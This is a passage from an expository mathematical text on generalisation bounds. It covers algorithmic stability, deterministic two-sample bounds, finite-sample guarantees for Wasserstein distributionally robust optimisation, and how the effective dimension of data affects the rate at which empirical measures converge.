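| Every empirical minimiser is within $\varepsilon$ of the best model | $p/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2 \approx 10^8$ | $10^{10}$ |
| The best algorithm is within $\varepsilon$ of the best model | $1/\varepsilon^2 = 10^4$ | $10^{10}$ |

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the last column applies to them if the guarantee uses only the Lipschitz constant in the parameters. These are worst cases over all data distributions, and a particular network on particular data may need far fewer samples.

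### Stability of the algorithm

A uniform bound needs $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so it cannot explain why some algorithms succeed with $1/\varepsilon^2$. Stability explains many of these cases. An algorithm is $\beta$-stable if replacing any one training point changes the trained model's loss by at most $\beta$ at every data point.

A $\beta$-stable algorithm has an average gap of at most $\beta$. Let $z'$ be a fresh data point, and train a second model with $z'$ in place of the training point $z_i$. All the points have the same distribution, so the original model's average loss on $z'$ equals the second model's average loss on $z_i$. The two training samples differ in one point, so the two models' losses on $z_i$ are within $\beta$ of each other. Averaging over $i$ gives the bound, which does not depend on the size of the class.

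Regularisation is one way to make an algorithm stable. Let the loss be convex and $G$-Lipschitz in the parameters, and let $\hat w$ minimise

$$F(w) = \hat R_n(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2.$$

Let $F'$ be the same function after the replacement of $z_i$ by $z'$, with minimiser $\hat w'$. Because of the quadratic penalty, each function rises by at least $\tfrac\lambda2|\hat w - \hat w'|^2$ between its own minimiser and the other one. Adding the two inequalities cancels every loss term except those at $z_i$ and $z'$:

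$$\lambda|\hat w - \hat w'|^2 \le \frac1n\bigl[\ell(\hat w', z_i) - \ell(\hat w, z_i) + \ell(\hat w, z') - \ell(\hat w', z')\bigr] \le \frac{2G}{n}|\hat w - \hat w'|.$$

The minimiser therefore moves by at most $2G/(\lambda n)$, and $\beta$ is at most $2G^2/(\lambda n)$. If the best model has norm at most $B$, the penalty costs at most $\lambda B^2/2$ in risk. Choosing $\lambda = 2G/(B\sqrt n)$ balances the two terms and gives

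$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat w) \le \min_{|w| \le B} R(w) + \frac{2GB}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $G = B = 1$ and a million samples, the average excess risk is at most 0.002 for any number of parameters. In Feldman's example, the quadratic penalty selects the origin, which is the best model. Burla and Livni trace this use of regularisation to Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff's 2002 work on stability.

The stability bound is useful only when the penalty is strong enough, with $\lambda$ well above $1/n$. Burla and Livni's bad example already has the curvature of a quadratic penalty with $\lambda = n^{-3/2}$, but for this $\lambda$ the bound is $2\sqrt n$, which is too large to be informative.

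Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. For $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on a convex problem, Bassily and colleagues show that the average gap is at most of order $\eta\sqrt T + \eta T/n$. With $T = n^2$ and $\eta = n^{-3/2}$, both terms are $n^{-1/2}$, and the training loss is also within order $n^{-1/2}$ of its minimum. Burla and Livni show that longer training can be harmful, because once $\eta T$ reaches order $n^{3/2}$, there are convex problems on which the excess risk stays bounded away from zero.

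These stability bounds hold for the average gap, and high-probability versions are harder to prove. *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate $\tilde{O}(1/n^2)$* (2024) proves one for empirical risk minimisation when the losses are non-negative, smooth, strongly convex and Lipschitz in the parameters. Its bound on the excess risk can shrink as fast as $1/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier proof based on uniform convergence of gradients reached the same rate, but only when $n$ exceeded a multiple of $p$.

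The dimension of the data can still enter through $G$. For a linear model, $G$ is the Euclidean norm of the input, so standard Gaussian data reintroduce a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

### Bounds between two samples

In the stability argument, the effect of changing the training data is a matter of geometry, and probability enters only when the fresh point and the training point change places. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, make this separation systematic. They define a generalisation bound as an inequality between two given samples:

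$$\hat R_{\text{out}}(w) \le \hat R_{\text{in}}(w) + \text{dissimilarity of the two samples},$$

where $\hat R_{\text{in}}$ is the average loss on the training sample and $\hat R_{\text{out}}$ is the average loss on another one. For losses that are $L$-Lipschitz in the data, duality gives such a bound with $L$ times the $W_1$ distance between the two empirical measures. Two independent samples in 100 dimensions usually lie far apart in $W_1$, however, so Raginsky and Recht use dissimilarities suited to particular algorithms.

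One example is a linear model that fits its training data exactly with the smallest possible norm. Let $w_{\text{in}}$ be this model, and let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the corresponding model after the addition of a new point $(x, y)$. Then

$$(y - w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)^2 \le \mathrm{dist}(x, \text{span of the training inputs})^2\,\bigl(|w_{\text{all}}|^2 - |w_{\text{in}}|^2\bigr).$$

The error is small if the new input is nearly a combination of old ones, or if fitting it barely increases the norm. They assume that the points are independent draws only after proving this. Suppose that some $w^*$ fits all the data exactly and that inputs have length at most $r$. Summing the inequality over growing samples makes successive norms cancel, so for some sample size up to $n$ the average squared error is at most $r^2|w^*|^2/n$.

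Their theorem on maximum-margin classifiers is just as short to state. Let $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ be any data with labels $y_i = \pm1$ that some linear classifier separates, with $|x_i| \le r$. Let $w_S$ be the vector of smallest norm with $y_i\, w_S \cdot x_i \ge 1$ for all $i$, and let $w_{-i}$ be the same classifier trained without point $i$. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max(1 - y_i\,w_{-i}\cdot x_i,\, 0) \;\le\; \frac{r^2|w_S|^2}{n}.$$

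The proof uses the dual of the training problem, which is to maximise $\sum_i\alpha_i - \tfrac12|\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i|^2$ over weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$. The maximum is $\tfrac12|w_S|^2$, and the weights $\beta_i$ that attain it satisfy $w_S = \sum_i\beta_iy_ix_i$ and sum to $|w_S|^2$. Let $h_i$ be the $i$-th term on the left-hand side of the theorem.

- Deleting $\beta_i$ leaves valid weights for the problem without point $i$. This gives $\tfrac12|w_S|^2 - \tfrac12|w_{-i}|^2 \le \tfrac12\beta_i^2|x_i|^2$.
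- Adding the weight $h_i/|x_i|^2$ on point $i$ to the best weights for the smaller problem gives valid weights for the full one. This gives $\tfrac12|w_S|^2 - \tfrac12|w_{-i}|^2 \ge h_i^2/(2|x_i|^2)$.

Together they imply $h_i \le \beta_i|x_i|^2 \le r^2\beta_i$, and summing over $i$ proves the theorem.

The distance from the separating plane to the nearest training point is $1/|w_S|$. If that margin is 0.1, $r = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side is 0.01. Every misclassified point contributes at least 1 to the sum, so leaving out each point in turn produces at most 100 mistakes. The bound holds in any dimension and for any separable data, including a time series or points that an adversary chose.

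If the points are independent draws from one distribution, each left-out point is a fresh test for a classifier trained on the other $n - 1$. If some vector of norm at most $B$ also always achieves $y\,w\cdot x \ge 1$, the probability of misclassifying a new point is at most $r^2B^2/n$. Raginsky and Recht note that this matches the best possible rate. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had proved the result in 1974, but they assumed independent draws from the start.

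Raginsky and Recht prefer to wait until last to assume that the data are independent draws from a fixed, unknown distribution. They think nobody can verify this assumption, even in principle, because it concerns a theoretical construct, whereas a sample size, a random seed or an observed difference in error between two samples can be inspected. They also object to the label "out-of-distribution", which people use to explain both a model's failures and its successes on new data.

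A statistical test can detect some departures from independence, such as a trend, but no finite dataset can establish that future points will come from the same source. As Raginsky and Recht acknowledge, anyone who uses the deterministic bounds to predict next year's error rate still has to assume something about next year's data. However, they can now make the weaker assumption that the dissimilarity in the bound will be small.

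Some methods do not split in this way. Raginsky and Recht name PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare distributions over models, and uniform bounds that rely on symmetry, such as those based on Rademacher complexity. The dimension-free bound for linear models is one of these symmetry-based bounds. Its proof attaches random signs by exchanging points between two samples, which is valid only because the exchange leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

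## Training against every distribution in a Wasserstein ball

Instead of bounding the risk after training, one can train a model to minimise a bound on the risk. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation does this by replacing the empirical risk with the largest expected loss under any distribution close to the empirical measure:

$$\hat R_\rho(w) = \sup_{Q:\;W_k(Q, P_n)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(w,\cdot), \qquad k = 1 \text{ or } 2.$$

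This quantity is the robust loss, and the distributions $Q$ form a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $P_n$. The robust loss equals the empirical risk when $\rho = 0$. A larger radius makes the robust loss more likely to exceed the risk, but it also loosens the bound and makes the trained model more conservative. Most of the theory concerns how small the radius can be.

### From a supremum over distributions to a penalty

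The supremum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a dual formula reduces it to a search over one number. Write $f$ for the loss of a given model. Let $Q$ be in the ball, and let $(X, Y)$ be the cheapest coupling of $P_n$ and $Q$, so that $\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{dist}(X,Y)^k \le \rho^k$. For every $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q f \;\le\; \lambda\rho^k + \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(Y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(X,Y)^k\bigr] \;\le\; \lambda\rho^k + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{z}\bigl\{f(z) - \lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(z, z_i)^k\bigr\}.$$

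The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for transport, and each training point moves to wherever the loss minus the penalty is greatest. The right-hand side no longer depends on $Q$, so its minimum over $\lambda$ bounds the robust loss. This minimum equals the robust loss whenever the loss grows no faster than $\mathrm{dist}^k$.

Suppose $k = 1$ and $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz in the data. When $\lambda = L$, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty, $\lambda$ times the distance moved, so the robust loss is at most $\hat R_n + \rho L$. In an unbounded space, it equals $\hat R_n + \rho L$ if the loss keeps rising with slope $L$ in some direction. Moving a fraction $\gamma$ of the mass at one training point a distance $\rho n/\gamma$ in that direction keeps the distribution within the ball for every $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ tends to zero, the increase in expected loss approaches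 $\rho L$, so the worst case is approached by moving a tiny amount of mass very far.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, work this out for linear models. Let the loss be $\varphi(w\cdot x - y)$, where $\varphi$ is convex and $L$-Lipschitz, and measure distances between pairs $(x, y)$ with some norm. The steepest slope of the loss is then $L$ times the dual norm of the vector $(w, -1)$, and

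$$\hat R_\rho(w) = \hat R_n(w) + \rho L\,\|(w,-1)\|_*.$$

If labels are fixed, the penalty becomes $\rho L\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures distance between inputs. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so Euclidean distance gives a penalty proportional to the Euclidean norm of the weights. The maximum norm gives a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, a standard method for fitting linear models with few non-zero weights. Several familiar forms of regularisation are therefore robust training with fixed labels.

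Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find fixing the labels counterintuitive, because this assumes that every future label has already occurred in the training data. They also tried a finite cost for changing a label, on pairs of similar handwritten digits with 500 training images. The average accuracy at telling 3 from 8 rose from 95.2% to 97.0% with a polynomial kernel, but only from 97.0% to 97.2% with a Gaussian kernel.

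For $k = 2$ the penalty is different. If $f$ is smooth, a small move from $z_i$ to $z$ changes the loss by about $\nabla f(z_i)\cdot(z - z_i)$, and the supremum in the dual is about $|\nabla f(z_i)|^2/(4\lambda)$. Minimising over $\lambda$ gives

$$\hat R_\rho \approx \hat R_n + \rho\,\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\nabla f(z_i)|^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

Gao bounds the error by $h\rho^2$, where $h$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. $W_2$ squares the distance of each move, so the worst case spreads short moves over many points. The penalty therefore depends on the slopes at the training points rather than the steepest slope anywhere. If a loss has slope 10 at 1% of the points and 0.1 at the rest, the $W_1$ penalty is $10\rho$, while the $W_2$ penalty is about $\rho$.

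### A ball large enough to contain the true distribution

If the ball contains $P$, then the robust loss is at least the risk for every model, because $P$ is one of the distributions in the supremum. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn based the first finite-sample guarantee on this observation in 2018. They took the radius from Fournier and Guillin's tail bound for $W_1(P, P_n)$. For data with tails lighter than exponential, and for large enough $n$, it is

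$$\rho = \Bigl(\frac{\ln(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Bigr)^{1/\max(2,\,d)},$$

with a slightly different formula at $d = 2$. The constants depend on the tails and on $d$.

The guarantee holds for every model at once, without restricting the model class. But the radius shrinks as slowly as $W_1(P, P_n)$ does, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data, compared with four times as much at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. In the digit experiment, where each image has 784 pixels and a label, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.99. For this experiment, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues chose the radius by cross-validation, which compares candidate values on held-out parts of the training data.

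Robust training does not by itself remove the exponent. When the robust loss equals $\hat R_n + \rho L$ and the radius $\rho$ is at least $W_1(P, P_n)$, the guarantee is again the duality bound $R \le \hat R_n + L\,W_1(P, P_n)$. But training now minimises the right-hand side, so it favours models with a small $L$.

### A ball that misses the true distribution

The robust loss only has to be at least the risk $R(w)$ for each model $w$ in the class. The ball therefore needs to contain some distribution for each model under which the expected loss is at least $R(w)$, but it does not have to contain $P$.

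The difference can be large. Take a million standard Gaussian data points in 100 dimensions and the linear losses $w \cdot x$. By the earlier volume count, a ball around $P_n$ needs a $W_1$ radius above 5.3 to contain $P$, whatever the sample. Let $m$ be the true mean minus the sample mean. Shifting every training point by $m$ gives a measure at distance $|m|$ from $P_n$, and every linear loss has the same expectation under it as under $P$. A radius of $|m|$ is therefore enough for all $w$. A smaller radius $\rho$ fails when $w$ points in the direction of $m$, because the expected loss under $P$ then exceeds the training loss by $w \cdot m = |w||m|$, which is more than the penalty $\rho|w|$. With 99% confidence, $|m|$ is at most 0.012.

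The class must still be restricted. The nearest-training-point function has a risk above 5.3 here, and its robust loss under $W_1$ is exactly $\rho$. A ball that works for all 1-Lipschitz losses therefore needs a radius above 5.3.

Jose Blanchet and colleagues turned the weaker requirement into a rule for choosing the radius. As Gao describes it, they look for the smallest ball that, with high probability, contains some distribution under which the truly best model is optimal. For estimating a mean by least squares, this is again the ball of radius $|m|$, since only distributions with the true mean make the true mean optimal. Their radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, which they proved is the best possible order asymptotically. Their analysis keeps the dimension fixed as $n$ grows, so it gives no guarantee at a particular sample size. The constant still depends on the dimension, since $|m|$ in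 the example is about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

For linear models, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove a guarantee at finite $n$. They assume light tails and a Lipschitz $\varphi$, and they restrict the weights in two ways. No coordinate may vary by more than $\Omega$ across the class, and the norm in the penalty must be at least $\omega > 0$. For the usual norms, the radius is then of order

$$\frac{\Omega}{\omega}\cdot\frac{p + \sqrt{p\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n},$$

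where $p$ is the number of inputs. The sample size must also be at least a multiple of $p^2$. Halving the radius now takes about four times the data in any dimension, but the factor $p$ is pessimistic, since the Gaussian example needs only $\sqrt p$.

The proof bounds the gap by the same number for every model, so it needs the lower limit $\omega$ to ensure that the penalty reaches that number even for the smallest weights. In regression, the entry $-1$ in $(w, -1)$ guarantees such a limit automatically. In classification, the condition excludes weights near zero.

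### Beyond linear models

Gao extends the $n^{-1/2}$ radius to general Lipschitz losses, for data that satisfy the transport-cost inequality $T_1(\tau)$. Let $L(w)$ be the Lipschitz constant in the data for model $w$. If the loss is also Lipschitz in the parameters and these range over a set of diameter $B$, a covering argument gives, up to small changes in the failure probability,

$$R(w) \le \hat R_n(w) + L(w)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(\ln(1/\delta) + p\ln(1 + 2Bn))}{n}} + O(1/n)$$

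for all $w$ at once. This resembles the earlier union bound over a cover, except that each model now has its own constant $L(w)$ in place of the largest constant in the class. The square root serves as the radius.

To replace the penalty with the robust loss, Gao needs losses that keep their steepest slope out to infinity, which not all losses do. Suppose a shop is deciding how much stock to order, and each unsold unit costs $h$ while each unit of unmet demand costs $b$. For this loss, Gao can show only that the robust loss adds at least a fraction $\min(h,b)/\max(h,b)$ of the full penalty. If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, the radius in the guarantee is nine times larger.

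A second theorem replaces the covering number with a local Rademacher complexity, which takes in only the models with small Lipschitz constants. Such models have small gaps, so it is wasteful to give them the same allowance as the steepest ones. Suppose that $\psi(r)$ bounds the Rademacher complexity of the models with $L(w)^2 \le r$, including scaled-down copies of steeper models, and let $r^*$ be the point where $\psi(r^*) = r^*$. Then

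$$R(w) \le \hat R_\rho(w) + 4r^* + \frac2n, \qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}} + \sqrt{4r^* + \frac2n}.$$

The failure probability is $e^{-t}$ times a factor that grows like $\log n$. For linear losses, $\psi(r) = \sqrt{r\,\mathbb{E}|x|^2/n}$, so $r^* = \mathbb{E}|x|^2/n$. The weights need no lower limit, because the additive terms cover models with very small $L(w)$.

The table compares the radii for the Gaussian example, with weights in the unit ball and 99% confidence.

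| Requirement | $W_1$ radius |
|---|---|
| Ball contains $P$ | above 5.3 |
| Gao, covering number | 0.055 |
| Gao, local Rademacher complexity | 0.028 |
| Smallest valid radius | 0.012 |

In this example Gao's better bound is conservative by a factor of about 2.4, and its additive term is only 0.0004.

The size of the radius also determines how much accuracy robust training may sacrifice. Let $\hat w$ minimise the robust loss, and let $w^*$ be the model with the lowest risk. If the robust loss plus a residual $\epsilon$ bounds the risk throughout the class, then

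$$R(\hat w) \le \hat R_\rho(\hat w) + \epsilon \le \hat R_\rho(w^*) + \epsilon \le \hat R_n(w^*) + \rho L(w^*) + \epsilon.$$

Since $w^*$ does not depend on the sample, the argument for a single fixed loss applies, and the empirical risk of $w^*$ is close to its risk. The excess risk is therefore at most about $\rho L(w^*)$. This bound is $0.028\,L(w^*)$ with the third radius in the table and more than $5.3\,L(w^*)$ with the first.

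Gao's radius for linear models is independent of the dimension only for some data, although Gao calls it dimension-independent. The constant in that result is $C = \ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{a|x|^2}$ for some $a > 0$. For standard Gaussian data, $C$ equals $-\tfrac d2\ln(1-2a)$, which grows in proportion to $d$. If the $i$-th coordinate has variance $1/i^2$ instead, $C$ stays bounded as $d$ grows.

Gao's $T_2$ bound, which has the root mean square gradient in place of $L(w)$, also extends from one loss to a class. For smooth losses with $p$ parameters, the residual is then of order $p/n$, up to logarithms. One application is a two-layer network with smooth activations and an orthonormal first layer, for which the radius is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. The width of the network therefore replaces the data dimension. The example assumes that the slope of the loss with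 respect to the prediction never falls below a positive constant. The logistic loss satisfies this on bounded data, but the squared error does not.

### Moving the sampling error into the radius

In Gao's theorems a residual remains outside the robust loss, and the radius has to shrink as $n$ grows for the residual to vanish. In 2023, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the residual by applying concentration directly to the dual formula. Let $\phi_\lambda(z_i)$ stand for the supremum inside the dual for $k = 2$, and suppose that the best price is at least some $\lambda_0 > 0$ for every model. Define

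$$e = \sup_{w,\;\lambda \ge \lambda_0} \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\,\phi_\lambda - \mathbb{E}_{P_n}\phi_\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

Then for every $\lambda \ge \lambda_0$,

$$\lambda\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_{P_n}\phi_\lambda \;\ge\; \lambda(\rho^2 - e) + \mathbb{E}_P\,\phi_\lambda.$$

Minimising both sides over $\lambda$ shows that the robust loss around $P_n$ is at least the robust loss around $P$ with squared radius $\rho^2 - e$. If $e \le \rho^2$, both are at least the risk. The sampling error reduces the radius instead of adding a term to the bound.

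The error $e$ is of order $1/(\lambda_0\sqrt n)$. In the smooth calculation above, the optimal multiplier is the root mean square gradient divided by $2\rho$, so $\lambda_0$ is of order $1/\rho$ unless the gradient vanishes. Hence $e$ is at most $\rho\rho_n$ with $\rho_n$ of order $\sqrt{(1+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$, and any radius above $\rho_n$ is large enough.

Azizian and colleagues assume that the sample space is compact and convex, and that the losses are twice differentiable, with uniform bounds on the losses and their derivatives. They also assume that the mean squared gradient stays above a positive constant across the class. The constant in $\rho_n$ depends on the number of parameters because the proof uses a chaining bound over the class. For a class that is Lipschitz in $p$ parameters, the chaining integral is of order $\sqrt p$.

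There is also an upper limit on the radius. If the ball is large enough that all the data can be moved to points where the loss is greatest, the robust loss equals the maximum of the loss and no longer depends on the sample. The critical radius is the smallest radius at which this happens for at least one model, and with some extra conditions on the maxima the theorem covers radii up to roughly half of it. The radius can therefore stay fixed as the sample grows. The bound then holds for every distribution $Q$ with $W_2^2(P, Q) \le \rho(\rho - \rho_n)$, so it also protects against a limited amount of distribution shift.

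The gradient condition excludes more cases than it seems to. Suppose the data take two values with equal probability, a distance 1 apart, and the loss is 0 at one and 1 at the other. Raising the expected loss by $s$ means moving mass $s$ a distance 1, which is a $W_1$ distance of $s$ but a $W_2$ distance of $\sqrt s$. With 10,000 data points, the empirical risk is too low by 0.012 or more in about one dataset in a hundred. To cover an error of 0.012, a $W_1$ ball needs a radius of 0.012, but a $W_2$ ball needs about 0.11. In general, the $W_2$ radius has to be of order $n^{-1/4}$. The same rate applies to any loss that is flat around each of two separate clusters and takes different values on them. Such a loss has zero gradient at every data point, so the largest expected loss over a small $W_2$ ball is barely above the empirical risk. Losses of this kind are also what make $T_2$ fail for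 such data.

### Networks with ReLU activations

Smoothness also rules out many neural networks, including those with ReLU activations. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, drop it. They allow any compact sample space, any continuous transport cost that is zero only for a point and itself, and any compact class of continuous losses with a finite entropy integral $I$, which is the chaining integral taken down to accuracy zero. The proof again moves the sampling error into the radius, and uses the convexity of the dual in $\lambda$ to find a lower limit $\lambda_0$ on the price without derivatives of the loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust loss is at least the risk for all models once $\rho > \alpha/\sqrt n$, where

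$$\alpha = 48\Bigl(M + \frac1{\lambda_0}\Bigr)\Bigl(I + \frac2{\lambda_0}\Bigr) + \frac{2M}{\lambda_0}\sqrt{2\ln\frac2\delta}$$

and $M$ is the largest absolute value of any loss. The sample size must also exceed a constant multiple of $\alpha^2$ divided by the square of the critical radius, which has to be positive.

The radius here limits the transport cost itself. This gives a $W_1$ radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ if the cost is distance, and a $W_2$ radius of order $n^{-1/4}$ if the cost is squared distance, because the limit then applies to $W_2^2$. The $n^{-1/4}$ rate is slower than that of Azizian and colleagues, but the two-valued example satisfies Le and Malick's assumptions, so no faster rate is possible under those assumptions alone.

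The entropy integral is of order $\sqrt p$ for linear models. It is infinite for the class of all Lipschitz functions on a cube when $d \ge 2$, because the logarithm of the covering number grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$. The theorem therefore excludes the kind of class that produced the exponent $1/d$. Le and Malick say it is unclear whether a dimension-free guarantee is possible for losses without a finite number of parameters.

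The constants are very large. For logistic regression with data in a ball of diameter $D$ and weights with norms between $\omega$ and $\Omega$, Le and Malick estimate that $\lambda_0$ is at least $\omega/(8(1+e^{D\Omega}))$. If $D$, $\omega$ and $\Omega$ all equal 1, this gives $1/\lambda_0 \approx 30$ and makes $\alpha$ about 85,000, even before including the contribution of $I$. With their estimate of $D^2$ for the critical radius, the theorem then requires more than $10^{11}$ samples. For deep networks, they prove that a positive $\lambda_0$ exists but don't estimate it, so the result establishes the rate without giving a usable radius.

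Both papers also treat a version of the problem with a relative-entropy penalty on the transport plan, which replaces the supremum in the dual with a smooth average. With this penalty, Azizian and colleagues no longer need the gradient condition, but their bound covers a smoothed risk, which is the expected loss after adding Gaussian noise, with spread proportional to $\rho$, to each new data point.

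### Independent draws and heavier tails

A Wasserstein ball can also be too large because it contains distributions that contradict what is known about the data. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2026) consider losses that depend on several independent draws from one unknown distribution, such as the noise at successive steps of a control system. An ordinary ball around the joint distribution includes distributions under which the draws are dependent, so they use a ball that contains only joint distributions under which the draws are independent and identically distributed.

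In one example from Kharitenko and colleagues, the loss is $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the reference distribution puts all its mass at 0, and each draw may have a mean square of at most $\rho$. If the draws are independent, the expected loss is the variance of one draw, which is at most $\rho$. The corresponding ordinary ball also allows $x_2 = -x_1$, so the worst case doubles to $2\rho$. But the set of product distributions is not convex, so the usual dual no longer applies when independence is required. They instead solve a sequence of convex problems, whose values converge to the correct one when the loss is concave in the data. Requiring independence does not lower the radius needed for an ordinary risk, because the loss then depends on a single new data point and the two balls coincide.

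Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, show that the assumptions on the tails can be too strong. Quantile regression predicts, for example, the level that demand will stay below 95% of the time. For the quantile at level $q$, its loss charges $q$ per unit when the outcome is above the prediction and $1-q$ per unit when it is below. This loss has a kink, so the smooth $W_2$ results do not cover it. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless find an exact formula. After minimising over the intercept, the robust loss equals the minimised empirical risk plus

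$$c\,\rho\,\|(w,-1)\|_*, \qquad c = \begin{cases}\max(q,\,1-q) & \text{for } W_1,\\ \sqrt{q(1-q)} & \text{for } W_2.\end{cases}$$

At $q = 0.95$ the constant is 0.95 for $W_1$ and 0.22 for $W_2$. The $W_1$ constant is the steepest slope of the loss. The $W_2$ constant is the root mean square slope when 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction, which agrees with the gradient penalty for smooth losses. The $W_2$ version also shifts the intercept and raises the predicted 95% quantile by about $2.1\,\rho\,\|(w,-1)\|_*$ compared with ordinary regularisation. Apart from rescaled and shifted versions, this is the only convex loss with such an exact formula for Wasserstein distances of order above 1.

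Zhang and colleagues also prove a finite-sample guarantee of order $n^{-1/2}$ that requires only finite moments. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues assume tails lighter than exponential, and Gao assumes $T_1$, which implies Gaussian tails. Neither assumption is necessary for the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, at least for quantile regression.

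## Other ways to count the dimension: support, smoothness, projection and finite precision

The bound $L\,W_1(P, P_n)$ requires only that the model have a Lipschitz constant, and its exponent $1/d$ is a worst case over data distributions and losses. A smaller effective dimension can sometimes replace $d$. This may happen if the data occupy only a thin part of the sample space, the loss is smoother than Lipschitz, the loss depends on the data only through a projection, or the data take finitely many values.

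### Data on a low-dimensional set

A photograph of a rigid object, under fixed light and against a plain background, depends only on the three angles that describe the object's orientation, however many pixels the camera has. If the image changes smoothly with the angles, the photographs lie on a three-dimensional surface in pixel space, and about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ cover it. The cell argument for the upper bound on $W_1$ involves only the cells that contain data, so the bound here has rate $n^{-1/3}$.

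Weed and Bach turn this idea into a definition. Let $N_\varepsilon(P, a)$ be the smallest number of balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ that cover all but a fraction $a$ of the mass of $P$. The lower and upper Wasserstein dimensions for $W_1$ are

$$d_*(P) = \lim_{a \to 0}\,\liminf_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln N_\varepsilon(P, a)}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}, \qquad d^*(P) = \inf\Bigl\{ s > 2 : \limsup_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln N_\varepsilon(P, \varepsilon^{s/(s-2)})}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)} \le s \Bigr\}.$$

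The upper dimension $d^*(P)$ and the lower dimension $d_*(P)$ both ignore a little of the mass. In the upper dimension, the ignored fraction is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so moving it across a space of diameter 1 adds less than $\varepsilon$ to $W_1$. The theorem bounds the average of $W_1(P, P_n)$ above by a quantity of order $n^{-1/s}$ for every $s > d^*(P)$. Counting balls gives a lower bound of order $n^{-1/t}$ for every $t < d_*(P)$.

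The two dimensions agree for well-behaved data. If the support is a compact manifold of dimension $d' > 2$ and $P$ has a density with respect to volume on it, both equal $d'$. The same holds for self-similar fractals, where $d'$ need not be a whole number. Data on a fractal can occupy zero volume and still have a high dimension. If each of 100 coordinates takes values only in the Cantor set, the set left after repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval, the support has dimension $100 \ln 2/\ln 3$, or about 63. For a million points, $n^{-1/d'}$ is 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the full cube.

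Kloeckner (2020), in *Empirical Measures*, shows that the rate $\log n/\sqrt n$ is exact for fractals of dimension exactly 2 made of well-separated copies of themselves. This is slightly slower than the rate $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for uniform data on the square. These fractals cannot be embedded in the plane with bounded distortion, so the result does not settle whether every distribution on the square achieves the faster rate.

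The bound would be useful for photographs of everyday scenes only if their effective dimension were very small. Suppose the photographs lay on a set of dimension 43, a tiny fraction of the number of pixels. With 1.28 million images, $n^{-1/43}$ is about 0.72. If the set were a 43-dimensional cube with uniform data, the volume count would put $W_1$ above 0.35 in the maximum norm. With this many images, the dimension would have to be about 6 for $n^{-1/d'}$ to fall to 0.1.

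One can estimate $d'$ by comparing nearest-neighbour distances in the full sample with those in a random half, since halving the sample should increase these distances by a factor of about $2^{1/d'}$. This factor is 1.016 for $d' = 43$ and 1.023 for $d' = 30$, so a small error in the measured ratio changes the estimate a lot.

The constants matter too. Weed and Bach's finite-sample bound, for a space of diameter 1 and $d' > 2$, is

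$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P, P_n) \le 27\Bigl(2 + \frac{1}{3^{d'/2 - 1} - 1}\Bigr)\, n^{-1/d'},$$

provided that the covering numbers grow no faster than $\varepsilon^{-d'}$ down to the scale $\varepsilon = n^{-1/d'}$. For $d' = 5$ the constant is about 60. Since $W_1$ can never exceed the diameter, the bound says nothing until $n$ passes 800 million.

### Data near a low-dimensional set

Camera noise adds a little independent variation to every pixel. This gives $P$ a density on the whole space, so the rate must eventually slow to $n^{-1/d}$. Weed and Bach show that the slowdown can begin at very large $n$. Suppose that all the data lie within $\varepsilon$ of a set of dimension $d'$ whose covering numbers satisfy a slightly stronger condition than the one above. Then the rate $n^{-1/d'}$ holds, with the same constant, for all $n \le (3\varepsilon)^{-d'}$. With $d' = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$,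 this range extends to $4 \times 10^{12}$ points, where the bound is 0.18. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it ends at about 41 million points, where the bound is still above 1.

Tight clusters are the simplest case. If the data lie in $m$ balls of radius $\Delta$, Weed and Bach prove that the average of $W_1$ is at most $12\sqrt{m/n}$ as long as $n \le m/(2\Delta)^2$. A direct argument gives a better constant. First correct the imbalance between the balls, which moves at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{m/n}$ of the mass on average, over a distance of at most 1. The rest of the mass stays in its own ball and moves at most $2\Delta$. Hence

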